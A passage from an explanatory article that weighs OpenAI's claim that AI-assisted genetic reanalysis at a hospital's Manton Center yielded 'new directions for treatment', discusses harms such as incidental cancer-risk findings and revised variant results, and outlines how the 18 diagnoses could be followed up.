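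### The claim of "new directions for treatment"

OpenAI went further than the study in its May 2026 customer story about the hospital, writing that cases were yielding answers "and, in some instances, new directions for treatment". The statement refers to the hospital's larger count of more than 40 diagnoses, which may or may not include the 18. OpenAI did not name any patient, gene or drug, or give the number of instances.

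The claim may well be true, since a few of the 40 or more diagnoses could plausibly have affected treatment. But "new directions" could also mean research leads. According to the same story, the work identified new gene targets and "potential therapeutic pathways". The unproved link between *S1PR1* and vitiligo would fit that description even if it has not changed anyone's care.

The hospital would need to publish at least one case with the diagnosis, the treatment before and after it, and the patient's response to support the stronger reading. It could leave out the patient's name, although a very rare condition can still make someone identifiable. Until then, the story is weak evidence that the diagnoses changed treatment.

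### Possible harms

A genetic finding can create new uncertainty about a patient's future. Brownstein and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man with a *de novo* variant of uncertain significance in the gene *NOTCH3*. Similar variants cause CADASIL, a disease of the small blood vessels in the brain that can lead to strokes. His records show no sign of CADASIL, and newer research links some *NOTCH3* variants to abnormal body fat, which fits some of his symptoms better and may explain part of his illness. But CADASIL usually appears later in adulthood, so the absence of signs at 19 is only partly reassuring about his risk of strokes.

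Sequencing can also reveal something nobody was looking for. Beggs told the OpenAI panel about a sick child whose DNA contained a variant, inherited from the mother, that raises the risk of breast cancer. When the team told the mother, who was a nurse, she realised why her sister, her own mother and an aunt had all had breast cancer. None of them had known it was genetic.

Beggs told this story to illustrate the value of sequencing, and the mother could now ask for earlier or more frequent screening. But she had agreed to testing to explain her child's illness, and it also revealed her own cancer risk. The child has the variant too, and may have had no say in learning about a risk that mainly matters in adulthood. Laboratories often let families decide in advance whether they want such findings. OpenAI does not report whether any of the 376 cases produced them.

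Healthy relatives who have a genetic test may also face a financial risk. US federal law generally stops health insurers from using the results against them, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Later evidence can also weaken a result. Before their pilot, Rockowitz and colleagues looked at reanalyses that doctors had requested from the testing laboratory. The laboratory had downgraded or removed a variant for two of the 34 patients whose original report had named a variant as the cause of their disease. Doctors had chosen which patients to have reanalyzed, so the rate may not apply more widely. But a family that has made decisions based on a result needs to hear about any revision.

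A diagnosis can also be disappointing if the disease has no treatment, especially for a patient who hoped it would turn out to be curable. Benton described her diagnosis as closure, but she had already lived with the disease for most of her life. Parents of a young child might react differently to learning that the child's condition has no treatment and is likely to get worse.

### The next stage at the Manton Center

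The OpenAI Foundation has given the Manton Center a grant to lead the next stage of the work. OpenAI says the money will support a low-cost genetics assistant that does not depend on one company's platform and helps clinical teams analyse rare disease cases faster and more consistently. OpenAI does not list follow-up of the 18 patients among the grant's purposes.

OpenAI calls for studies that compare the method with standard practice, including its effects on care. Spichak reports that the hospital also wants to measure whether using the model changes patients' care. Neither gives a timetable.

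A small study would be enough for a basic follow-up of the 18 diagnoses. Researchers could compare each living patient's medicines, tests and specialist visits in the year before and the year after diagnosis, and record any tests that relatives had. They would need to decide beforehand what counted as a change, and to analyse the rediscoveries separately, measuring from the date of the original diagnosis. For conditions that progress slowly, one year would be long enough to detect a new prescription or referral but not to show whether the patient's health had improved.

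The new tool could make this kind of tracking harder. Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that patients should not have to come to a major medical center to have every variant properly evaluated, and that the aim is to make the tool accessible to everyone. If doctors elsewhere use it, their patients' outcomes will be recorded at many different hospitals. The Manton Center would need agreements to collect those outcomes, preferably before the first results go out.
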